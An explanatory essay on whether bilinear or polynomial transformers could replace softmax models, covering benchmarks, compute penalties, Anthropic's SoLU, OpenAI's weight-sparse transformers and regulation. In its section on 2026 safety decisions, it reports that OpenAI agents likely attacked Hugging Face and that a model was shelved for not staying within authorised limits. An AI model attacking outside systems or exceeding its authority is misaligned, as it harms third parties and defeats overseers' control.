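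Both teams also fine-tuned their models on language tasks. In Shazeer's tests, the bilinear model scored 83.8 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the same as ReLU and below SwiGLU's 84.4. On the harder SuperGLUE, it scored 73.8, between ReLU's 72.8 and SwiGLU's 74.6. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it gave exact answers most often, 83.8% of the time against 83.2% for ReLU and 83.4% for SwiGLU. Fedus and colleagues also found that the bilinear model's SuperGLUE score, 75.3, fell between ReLU's 71.7 and SwiGLU's 76.0. In English-to-German translation, their bilinear model scored 26.5, against 26.6 for ReLU and 27.0 for SwiGLU. With one run per model, most of these differences are too small to separate from chance.

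Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. When they gave all the models the same training time, the difference disappeared, which implies that each SwiGLU step took about 6% longer on their machine. They report similar results at every size they tried.

The tie at equal time depends on the software, though. Fedus and colleagues, training on Google's own chips, measured 3.59 steps per second for the bilinear layer and 3.53 for SwiGLU, a difference of under 2%. If SwiGLU kept its 6% advantage in data at those speeds, a bilinear model would need between 4% and 5% more time. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a more efficient implementation, one that fuses several operations into one GPU program, could change their result. A developer who is short of good training text should care more about the data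 figure than the time figure.

All of these models were bilinear from the start. When Pearce and colleagues instead converted a trained SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, its loss rose by about 0.05.

### Replacing attention as well

Softmax is harder to give up. The main evidence comes from *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, for which Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The models covered every combination of MLP layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He compared how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

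Replacing SwiGLU with the bilinear layer made essentially no difference, but replacing softmax with bilinear attention did, and the full tensor transformer needed about 4% more batches than the standard model. Riggs thinks bilinear attention could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax. He doesn't derive this range, so it is best read as an informed guess about how much the problems below could change the result.

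Softmax attention ran much faster in his experiment because it used a ready-made GPU program (a kernel) that has no equivalent for bilinear attention. He didn't want to write one, so he assumed that both kinds would take the same time per step. The 4% therefore measures data, and estimates time only if that assumption holds. The assumption may favor bilinear attention, which has to compute two tables of scores where softmax attention computes one.

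Bilinear attention also had about 10% more parameters, because it needs a second pair of query and key matrices. In one of the models Riggs released, which has 18 layers and a width of 1,152, these matrices add about 48 million weights, which agrees with his figure. If each step took 10% longer, 4% more steps would mean about 14% more computation, close to the worst case in his range. Shazeer avoided the extra parameters by shrinking the layers that had more matrices, and Riggs could have done the same by making the attention narrower.

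He tried to check the effect of the additional matrices with another baseline, differential attention, which is claimed in published work to need 36% fewer tokens or 38% fewer parameters. In his code it did about 100% worse, which he suggests could be due to a scaling problem, badly chosen settings or a bug. Whatever the cause, he can't use this baseline to measure how much the additional parameters helped.

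The settings could also have hurt bilinear attention. Riggs started from an older version of modded-nanoGPT, a public codebase for training models of GPT-2's size. Other people had tuned its learning rates and other details for softmax attention, which puts a new design at a disadvantage. In his first runs, on models about the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor variants did much worse. He considers whether they improve with size, but thinks it more likely that the codebase works best for small softmax models.

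Fedus and colleagues found that most of the design changes they tested brought no meaningful improvement, and that many of the changes that did help were small or had originated in the codebase the team was using. They recommend trying any new design in several unrelated codebases before trusting it. Bilinear MLP layers have done well in two sets of experiments outside Google, by Pearce and colleagues and by Riggs. But the case for bilinear attention rests on one codebase, one dataset and one target loss, at the only size where it came close.

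Riggs also notes that he tested nearly the simplest design, which would square a single table of scores. He expects that much more efficient variants exist. If so, the 4% reflects this layer more than polynomial attention in general.

### Long sequences

Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Bilinear attention can avoid this. Each of its weights is a product of two scores, and each score multiplies a query by a key. The product can be rearranged so that everything about the query is on one side and everything about the key on the other. For queries and keys with two entries,

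(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂) = a₁c₁·b₁d₁ + a₁c₂·b₁d₂ + a₂c₁·b₂d₁ + a₂c₂·b₂d₂,

where a and c come from the position that is looking and b and d from the position it looks at. The model can now add up the second part over all the positions once, and reuse the total for every query. In softmax attention, the exponential and the division by the total tie query and key together, so this rearrangement isn't available.

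The drawback is that two lists of d numbers become one list of d², where d is the size of each query. For a sequence of length n, ordinary attention takes about n²d multiplications and the rearranged version about nd³, so the rearranged version takes fewer when n is greater than d².

Riggs illustrates this with d = 128, which he takes from DeepSeek-V3, and says that bilinear attention takes fewer multiplications for sequences longer than 1,600 tokens. He appears to have meant 16,000, since 128² is 16,384 and his inequality a line earlier has 16,000. The rearranged version would take about ten times as many multiplications as ordinary attention at 1,600 tokens, and about one sixtieth as many at a million tokens, his other example. His released model with a width of 1,152 has nine attention heads, so d is 128 there too.

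A language model can look only at earlier tokens, so in practice it would have to update the total after each one. With d = 128, the total has d³ entries, or about 2 million, for each head. That number doesn't grow with the length of the text, while the stored keys and values of ordinary attention do, so the total takes less space once the text is longer than about 8,000 tokens.

This saving limits what attention can express. Before the model hides later tokens, the table of weights in bilinear attention has rank (the number of independent rows) at most d², however long the sequence is, while softmax attention can have full rank. For example, a head that looks only at the previous token needs a table of rank n − 1 for a sequence of n tokens, so a bilinear head with d = 128 can't do this exactly for 20,000 tokens. The limit only affects sequences longer than d² tokens, because shorter ones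 have tables too small to reach it. Bilinear attention also starts to save computation at that length, so good results on shorter sequences can't show what it would lose on the long ones where it is useful for saving computation.

*Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) offers some clues from a closely related form of polynomial attention, in which a single score is raised to a fixed power. Power 2 corresponds to the squared version that Riggs calls the simplest. An earlier study had found that power 4 matched softmax at a length of 4,096 tokens. In the 2025 paper, which used longer training texts of up to 8,192 tokens for power 2 and 65,536 for power 4, both fell behind softmax, and power 2 fell behind much more. The running total took 39 megabytes for power 2 and 14 gigabytes for power 4.

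Higher powers work at moderate scale. *PolySketchFormer* (2023) replaced softmax with polynomials of degree 4 or more in models from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 large, and found comparable performance in pre-training, in tests with a few examples in the prompt, and on synthetic tasks. But a fourth power loses both advantages of the bilinear version. It would turn each list of 128 numbers into a list of 128⁴, or about 268 million, and *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) calls exact calculation at this size impractical for real models. It would also raise the degree of an attention layer from 5 to 9, which makes the stacked model harder to analyse. The same paper describes an existing design, BASED, that stays with degree 2 but compresses the queries and keys first and adds a separate attention mechanism for nearby tokens. It reports strong language-modelling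 results for BASED, so degree 2 may be enough when another mechanism handles some of the attention.

### Would the gap stay small in larger models?

To find out whether the 4% penalty would hold in much larger models, researchers would have to train a series of models of increasing size and fit a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, P the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponents matter most, since they determine how quickly the loss falls as the model and its training data grow.

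As an invented example, suppose a standard and a polynomial model have the same loss at 500 million parameters, but α is 0.30 for the first and 0.29 for the second. With unlimited data, a polynomial model would need 27% more parameters to match a standard model a thousand times that size. The 0.01 difference in α would be almost undetectable in one experiment at a single size.

Nobody appears to have published a scaling law for tensor transformers or replicated Riggs's experiment in a larger model. His results at two model sizes can't establish a scaling law, because he thinks the settings distorted the smaller runs. He has said that if a hundred people worked on the approach, a few of them should study scaling laws.

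*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) contains the closest published comparison. It reproduces results that Shen and colleagues obtained in 2024 by training models of several sizes with and without softmax. All the designs performed about equally well at each size on tests of linguistic ability, but softmax was consistently better on tests of retrieval, which require a model to find a particular piece of information in its input. None of the alternatives to softmax was bilinear attention, but a limit on rank would be expected to hurt retrieval in particular. Riggs measured only average loss on web text, which could easily hide the difference.

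There is also a theoretical argument that multiplication helps models scale. Shazeer jokingly attributed the success of his layers to "divine benevolence", and Queiruga (2026) proposes an explanation in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*. He considers a single layer that has to reproduce a smooth function of one input.

A ReLU layer approximates the curve with straight segments. Each unit adds one bend, so n units divide the interval into about n pieces of width 1/n. If the curve is smooth, the error within a piece shrinks with the square of the width. A gated layer multiplies the ReLU of one weighted sum by another weighted sum, so it approximates the curve with pieces of parabolas. A parabola can match the curvature as well as the two ends, so the error shrinks with the cube of the width. Doubling the number of parameters therefore divides the error by four for the ReLU layer and by eight for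 the gated layer.

Queiruga's measurements agree with this calculation. On a test curve with two humps, the error fell as P^−2.18 for the ReLU layer and P^−3.12 for the gated one. The advantage was smaller on problems with more inputs. On a real five-input dataset of aerofoil noise, the exponents were −0.25 and −0.39, and on a dataset of California house prices both were −0.09. He cautions that the effect may not dominate in large models on real data, because the functions that language models learn may not be smooth enough.

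The result favours multiplicative layers over plain ReLU layers, but it doesn't show whether bilinear layers or SwiGLU work better, because Queiruga's gated layer keeps its ReLU. The ReLU creates the boundaries between the pieces. Without it, every unit computes a quadratic function over the whole interval, and the sum of any number of these is still a quadratic, ax² + bx + c. On his test, a single bilinear layer would find the best-fitting parabola, which can't follow two humps, and adding more units wouldn't reduce the error.

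A transformer is much less restricted than Queiruga's one-input case. With 1,152 inputs, each output of a bilinear layer has about 660,000 possible coefficients, far more than the layer's weights can set independently, so adding units can keep helping. Stacking layers also raises the polynomial's degree. But Queiruga's argument doesn't show that a deep bilinear model would improve as quickly as a deep SwiGLU model, and the one-input case is at least a reason to check.

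*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) attributes the success of gated layers instead to how fast they train. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-layer ReLU network learns faster at first and a gated one overtakes it later. The gated network in the proof also contains a ReLU, so the theory leaves the same question open.

### Costs without measurements

The experiments above mostly measure pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then post-train their models, using examples, human feedback and reinforcement learning to teach them to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The fine-tuning tests by Shazeer and by Fedus and colleagues come closest to testing this stage, but they cover only MLP layers and short tasks such as answering questions and summarising. No published study seems to have put a tensor transformer through modern post-training.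 A small difference in pre-training loss might disappear during post-training, or it might grow in long tasks that depend on finding details in earlier text.

There are also no figures for how fast a finished model produces answers. One reader of Riggs's post suggested that this could matter more than training speed, since it determines what users experience and what it costs to serve them. Polynomial attention could take less compute than softmax on long documents, but on short ones it would need a good kernel to compete.

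Riggs's comparison covers models trained only to predict text, so it doesn't measure how much capability is lost by also making a polynomial model easy to read. An exact description of such a model can still be far too long to read, so a researcher may want to add a training penalty that pushes the weights towards simpler structure. Riggs says that polynomial models make it easier to define such a target precisely and optimise for it, but that doing so would reduce capability further. He gives no figure, and nobody has measured this loss in language models.

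Pearce and colleagues' work on image classifiers suggests that this second loss of capability can occur, since they had to weigh accuracy when they chose the noise that cleaned up the eigenvectors. A language model would presumably need a different method, with a different loss of capability.

Even without such a penalty, the 4% figure is for a model that is not quite polynomial, because Riggs normalises the queries and keys. He hopes to find a way around this. Until someone trains the same model without that step, we won't know how much capability a strictly polynomial transformer loses.

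## Would frontier developers accept the cost?

Frontier developers probably wouldn't switch to a polynomial architecture yet, partly because it would slow them down. If the results from models of 500 million parameters held at frontier scale, a developer that switched would fall about a month behind its rivals at the pessimistic end of Riggs's range. OpenAI accepted a two-week delay for safety reasons in 2026, but developers have much less reason to accept this one, because nobody can yet read a large polynomial model well enough to make it safer or more useful than a standard one.

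### The sceptical argument

The argument that no frontier developer will make the switch has four steps:

1. Frontier developers compete on capability. Customers and investors move towards whichever company has the strongest model.
2. A polynomial architecture makes a model weaker for a given budget, and the loss applies to every model the company trains from then on.
3. The loss compounds. A company with weaker models earns less and buys fewer chips, so its next models fall further behind.
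4. No developer will therefore accept such a handicap, however small it is and however much easier the model becomes to understand.

Researchers at Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, have made part of this argument. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, so a company that adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more to get a model of the same quality. They considered this "a tough sell, even if the interpretability improvements were dramatic", but thought a small loss of performance might still be worth accepting for a large gain in interpretability.

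Developers compete on capability, although customers also care about price, speed and reliability. The rest of the argument depends on how large the loss in capability is and whether it grows.

### Turning a cost into a delay

A percentage of extra compute is hard to judge on its own, but it can be converted into time. Suppose a polynomial model needs c times as much compute as a standard model to reach the same capability, and the compute that developers put into training grows by a factor of g each year. A developer using the standard design reaches a certain level today. A rival with the same budget and a polynomial design reaches it when its compute has grown c-fold. That takes t years, where gᵗ = c, so

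t = ln(c) / ln(g).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that g is about 5. The table also gives the delays for slower growth, since nobody knows how long the current pace will last.

| Compute needed, relative to a standard model | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay if compute grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 9 days | 13 days |
| 1.15× | 1 month | 1.5 months |
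| 1.5× | 3 months | 4.4 months |
| 2× | 5 months | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 25 months |

The 4% in the first row is the extra data that Riggs's tensor transformer needed, and the 15% in the second is the worst case in his estimate. In his best case, where bilinear attention is 10% better than softmax, the polynomial developer would be about three weeks ahead.

The delays are short because compute grows so fast, but the cost can still be large. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run would have to spend another $150 million to make up for a 15% penalty without waiting.

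In *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs writes that he highly doubts anyone will deploy tensor networks as frontier models if they scale much worse than standard ones, "say 50%". That is a delay of three months if he means 1.5 times the compute, or five months if he means that the models are half as efficient. He doesn't explain why he draws the line there, and the formula can't determine where it belongs, because a company with a comfortable lead could absorb a delay that might push another out of the leading group.

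### Does the handicap grow?

A constant compute penalty doesn't by itself make a developer fall further behind each year. If polynomial models always need 15% more compute, and compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a developer that uses them will be about one month behind both now and in five years.

The gap would widen if polynomial models improved more slowly with scale. If the invented scaling exponents from the previous section, 0.30 for the standard design and 0.29 for the polynomial one, applied to compute, a polynomial developer starting from equal performance would fall behind by about 13 more days each year, or two months after five years. The real exponents could be closer together or much further apart. Without a published scaling law for tensor transformers, nobody can say whether the difference would be minor or a reason to abandon the design.

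Lost revenue could also widen the gap. If being behind reduced the developer's sales enough that its compute grew 4.5-fold a year while its rivals' grew fivefold, it would fall another 24 days behind every year, even if the architectures scaled equally well. Developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a weaker model could slow the work on its successor. But any delay could have these effects, including one caused by a failed training run or a late chip delivery, and it isn't obvious that a single month would be enough to cause them.

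So the claim that the loss compounds is plausible if the penalty is large or grows with scale. If the penalty is small and constant, the claim also assumes that a company would lose a lot of business by being a few weeks late.

### What the delay leaves out

The formula covers only training compute, but a developer also pays for compute each time the model answers a customer. The distinction matters for the 4% figure, because needing more training data doesn't make a finished model more expensive to run, while the extra matrices and second table of scores in bilinear attention do. Waiting a month wouldn't remove that extra serving cost.

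The lack of a GPU program for bilinear attention is a smaller obstacle. One reader of Riggs's post pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could already write decent GPU programs. Frontier developers also employ engineers who write such programs, and they would only have to write this one once.

The tuning already done for standard designs could matter more. Settings tuned for softmax may have exaggerated the penalty in Riggs's experiment, and Elhage and colleagues said the same could be true of their own design, which they tested with settings chosen for the standard one. Still, a company would have to pay for retuning before it knew how much of the gap would close.

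Finally, a design that works in small models can fail in large ones. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues give the example of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace fixed activation functions with learned curves that a person can plot and inspect. They cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues, who found that these networks often require heavy computation, train unstably and perform worse than standard MLPs as models or inputs get larger. A developer that committed months of computing to a polynomial model would be taking a similar risk.

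A frontier developer could reduce that risk cheaply by training a series of models of increasing size. Riggs spent about $500 on computing for all his experiments. A thousand times as much would be $500,000, which is small next to the millions that Elhage and colleagues quoted for one large model in 2022. Frontier developers should therefore be asked to run this modest experiment first.

### Anthropic's softmax linear units

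Two frontier developers have designed language models to be easier to interpret, and what happened to those designs is relevant to the sceptical argument. Anthropic tried first. In 2022 its researchers were struggling with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They wanted a layer that would encourage the model to give each concept its own neuron.

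Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each hidden number by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The layer was designed to make individual neurons readable. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays about the same, but one spread over many neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The layer is neither polynomial nor bilinear.

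On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, recovered the lost performance. With this change, models of up to 50 billion parameters all performed like standard models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

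To measure interpretability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design it used. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and judged whether one concept explained at least 80% of the neuron's strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the new design raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer, 50-billion-parameter model, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. The researchers didn't know why, and took the result as a reason to test interpretability ideas on large models.

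The LayerNorm could also scale back up signals that SoLU had shrunk because they were spread thinly over many neurons. This let the model keep mixing features together in small activations that the researchers weren't looking at. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text. The check was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the difference was large. Elhage and colleagues warned that these hidden features could give researchers a false sense of having understood everything.

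They later lost confidence in the test itself, because a neuron can respond to one concept when it fires strongly and to several others when it fires weakly. In 2023 Anthropic gave up on the broader approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that the company had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

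They explained why with a toy example. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two features.

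Bricken and colleagues stopped this work because the neurons didn't become cleanly interpretable. They had expected a large loss of performance but thought that success would still be very useful for research. The episode therefore doesn't support the claim that companies reject interpretable designs because they perform worse.

Their argument applies only partly to polynomial models. It concerns single neurons, while the analysis of a bilinear layer combines all the hidden units into interaction matrices and doesn't require individual units to have clear meanings. But polynomial language models train on the same kind of loss, and Pearce and colleagues still needed sparse autoencoders to find meaningful outputs in theirs. The SoLU results also raise the question of whether a polynomial model that matches standard performance still packs features together, but somewhere researchers don't look.

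Anthropic does not appear to have said that any model it sells uses SoLU. Developers disclose little about their architectures, so one still might, but the company's 2023 assessment makes that unlikely.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI tried a design that takes much more compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao (not the Gao who led the survey), Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough connections that a person might be able to trace them.

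The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quote, and searched for the smallest part of each model that could do each task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a standard (dense) model with the same overall loss.

For the quote task, the circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching quote. The circuit still did the task when the team froze every other node at its average value, and the model did badly when they removed only the circuit.

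Understanding a circuit also allowed the team to predict mistakes. To detect nested lists, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The team predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause the model to miss the nesting, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability. Each of the three circuits the team studied closely took a researcher about a day, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the two more complicated ones without examples of the task.

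Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. If available compute grows fivefold a year, that amounts to a delay of roughly three to four years. Much of the gap comes from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on its specialised matrix units, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. The matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers, which weights scattered among zeros don't form. Better software could help, but the team concluded that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones. The team also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

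Polynomial models don't have this hardware problem, because their layers multiply full matrices, which is the operation the chips do best. Their lower cost makes them far more realistic candidates for a frontier model than weight-sparse ones. But OpenAI's weight-sparse design currently has stronger results. Its researchers can draw complete circuits for several tasks in a transformer with both attention and MLP layers, and nobody has shown this for a tensor transformer.

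In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team wrote that they will probably never be able to pretrain frontier models with this design. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to learn from it how larger models work.

They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one through what they call bridges. At each layer, one small network translates the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. During training, they ran text through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and penalised differences from the dense model's predictions. They want the sparse model to do the same computation in a form people can read.

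They tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that recorded the type of an opening quote, changed it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A second experiment changed whether the model treated a line of code as the start of a loop, and the effect went in the expected direction but was weaker. They describe these results as preliminary.

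If bridges worked at scale, a developer could keep selling its standard model and use the readable copy only for analysis, so customers would not have to pay the copy's serving cost. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest saving more by training the copy only on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception. However, the explanation would be only as good as the bridge, so the fidelity gap that interpretable architectures are meant to close would remain.

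OpenAI has not reported using a weight-sparse model in a product. Its article *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the models as much smaller than frontier ones, with large parts still unexplained. Other researchers have used the weights and code that OpenAI released. For example, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which is not true of the dense model in the same study. OpenAI also suggests more efficient ways of training for interpretability, which "might be easier to put in production". Polynomial models would fit that description if their low cost held up and researchers could read them.

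No developer has yet had to decide whether to adopt a design with a clear benefit and a penalty of a few per cent, which is the choice the sceptical argument describes. SoLU with a LayerNorm lost almost no performance but left features hidden. Weight sparsity gave clear circuits but was so inefficient that its own developers considered it impossible to use in frontier models.

### What developers gave up in 2026

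OpenAI's safety decisions in 2026 give some idea of how a developer might weigh such a penalty. In July, a large group of its agents likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

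If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay is equivalent to needing about 6% more compute, which is more than the 4% extra data in Riggs's experiment. At least one leading developer has accepted a delay of this size for safety, so the claim that no developer will accept any handicap is too strong.

OpenAI later gave up potential revenue as well as time by shelving a finished model. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product and a legal risk, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for the decision.

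Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, by contrast dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

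That condition is the best recent support for the sceptical argument. A company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety has written into its rules that its willingness to wait depends on how far ahead it is. Under the delay formula, a developer's lead limits how much delay it can accept for safety without falling behind. With a three-month lead, it could adopt a design that needs 1.5 times the compute and still draw level with its closest rival. Without a lead, even a 4% penalty would put it slightly behind. Any lead used on architecture is also unavailable for longer testing or a pause after an incident.

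OpenAI's pause is limited evidence that a developer would change its architecture. OpenAI's managers paused in response to an attack that had already happened, and they could resume whenever they were satisfied. Researchers could do other work during the pause and the company could keep adding chips, so it could recover some of the lost time. A developer has to choose an architecture before training starts, when nobody has yet seen the model misbehave. It bears the cost again with every new model, and if it changes its mind, it has to train a new model from the beginning.

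The benefit of a pause is also easier to see than that of a polynomial architecture. If OpenAI had kept training, it might have had another incident within weeks. The benefit of a polynomial architecture is only that researchers may one day be able to find such problems in the weights.

If that promise came true, a developer could detect a dangerous tendency early. Avoiding one two-week pause for each generation of models would make up for a compute penalty of about 6%, and avoiding a shelved release would probably be worth much more. This is the most promising commercial argument for a polynomial frontier model. But nobody has demonstrated the capability it depends on, even at the size of GPT-2 small, and the behaviour that worried OpenAI appeared in models that carry out long tasks with tools.

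### What regulation or coordination would change

The sceptical argument is mostly that a developer would fall behind its rivals, so it weakens if every developer takes the same penalty. Suppose a law or an agreement required all of them to use readable architectures, and the penalty was 15%. The whole industry would reach each level of capability about a month later, and nobody would lose customers to a rival that had kept softmax. A condition like Anthropic's, which ties a pause to having a lead, would then matter much less, because a shared delay wouldn't reduce anyone's lead.

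The rule only works if it covers all the serious competitors. A national law that left out foreign developers would put the companies it covered at a disadvantage again. This matters less if the penalty is small, since a month's delay leaves outsiders little room to catch up, but a penalty that grew with scale would make the rule harder to maintain every year.

A rule about architecture would be easier to check than many other safety rules. An inspector with access to the code can quickly see whether a model contains softmax or Swish, while checking that a company tested a model thoroughly takes much more judgement. But a company could follow the rule and gain nothing, because a deep polynomial model would pass the inspection even if its developer understood it no better than a standard model. SoLU shows that a design can pass a test of readability while still hiding features.

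A better rule would require a result, such as showing from a model's weights that it has no hidden trigger of a certain kind, and let the developer choose the architecture. Companies would then have a direct commercial reason to adopt a polynomial design if it were the cheapest way to comply. Regulators can't sensibly impose such a rule on frontier models today, because no developer could meet it with any architecture. Such rules are easier to imagine for smaller systems in sectors that already have safety regulators, where a buyer may care more about a guarantee than about a few per cent more capability.

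## Are narrow, high-stakes systems a better first use?

Cost matters far less for a small model that does one job in a hospital or a bank than for a frontier model, so the argument about falling behind rivals mostly doesn't apply to narrow systems. But their explanations have to meet a higher standard, because a buyer who pays extra for a readable model needs them to be correct when lives or money are at stake. Nobody can yet provide such explanations for a polynomial network of useful size, and regulators don't require them.

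### The argument from small models

Riggs set out the case in May 2026 in *Black Boxes for Low Stakes, Interpretable AI for High Stakes*. He would leave general black boxes to work that people can check, such as mathematical proofs and some code, and use narrow, readable models where failure is costly. His argument has four steps:

1. Models built for one task are small. Image networks in medicine have about 10 to 150 million parameters.
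2. A company could therefore afford a readable model even if it were ten times less efficient.
3. Buyers would pay for its robustness.
4. Once such a product is on sale, regulators can require other companies to match it.

The arithmetic behind the second step looks right. Riggs spent $500 on all his language-model experiments, and ten times that is $5,000, which is little compared with the cost of collecting scans and testing a medical product. Image networks do more arithmetic per parameter than this comparison accounts for, because they reuse the same weights across the whole picture, but the bill would still be modest.

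The tenfold overhead is hypothetical. Riggs's worst case for a plain tensor transformer is 15%, so training penalties that push a model towards simpler structure could add a lot more overhead before the total reached tenfold.

His argument is weak here because he considers only the extra computing. Scans of patients with a particular disease are scarcer than web text, and a model that trains ten times longer on the same scans may memorise them. A hospital may not have even the 4% extra data that his tensor transformer needed, and a polynomial network for medical images could need more or less than that.

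If the cost of computing hardly matters, polynomial models also lose their main advantage over OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as dense networks, so a model that costs $500 to train as a dense network would cost $50,000 to $500,000. Some medical companies would pay that for circuits a person can trace. OpenAI's team could also keep its models readable up to about the size of the smaller models in Riggs's range.

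The third step has the least evidence. Riggs expects a "multi-billion dollar industry" and imagines a company selling a model that has revealed the biological signs of dementia, but he doesn't name a buyer who has asked for such a model.

### Mammograms and Tylenol

Riggs offers two precedents for the fourth step. In 1987, by his account, the American College of Radiology began to offer voluntary accreditation for the image quality of mammograms (breast X-rays). Only half of the facilities applied, and only half of those passed. In 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory through the Mammography Quality Standards Act. Riggs hopes the first company with a readable product will lobby for a similar law, which would help its sales as well as patients.

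This precedent shows that a voluntary standard can become law within five years even if most of an industry doesn't meet it at first. But the accreditors already had a test they could apply to an image, and a quarter of the facilities could pass it. Interpretability has no agreed test, and no polynomial network of useful size would pass a demanding one. Image quality also has an obvious connection to finding tumours, while someone would still have to show that a radiology model with readable weights misses fewer of them.

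The second precedent dates from 1982, when seven people died after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. Within two months the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on tamper-evident packaging. Riggs thinks the rules came so quickly because manufacturers already knew how to make the packaging. He infers that an AI disaster could lead to a law just as quickly if the remedy were ready.

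That is a good reason to develop remedies before a disaster, but the packaging was unusually easy to adopt. It left the drug unchanged, and any customer could see whether a seal was broken, whereas checking an explanation of a neural network takes a specialist. After an accident with a medical model, a regulator might also prefer a simpler remedy, such as withdrawing the product or requiring a doctor to confirm each result.

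Regulation followed in both cases, and Riggs doesn't look for safer technologies that regulators never required. The two cases support his claim that a law can follow once a remedy exists, but they aren't evidence that this remedy will exist.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Riggs's division between low and high stakes is older than his essay. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) pointed out that the field developed on low-stakes problems such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision a single error may be too many. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the fullest version of the case. In it, Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people who make such decisions should use models that are readable from the start instead of relying on post-hoc explanations.

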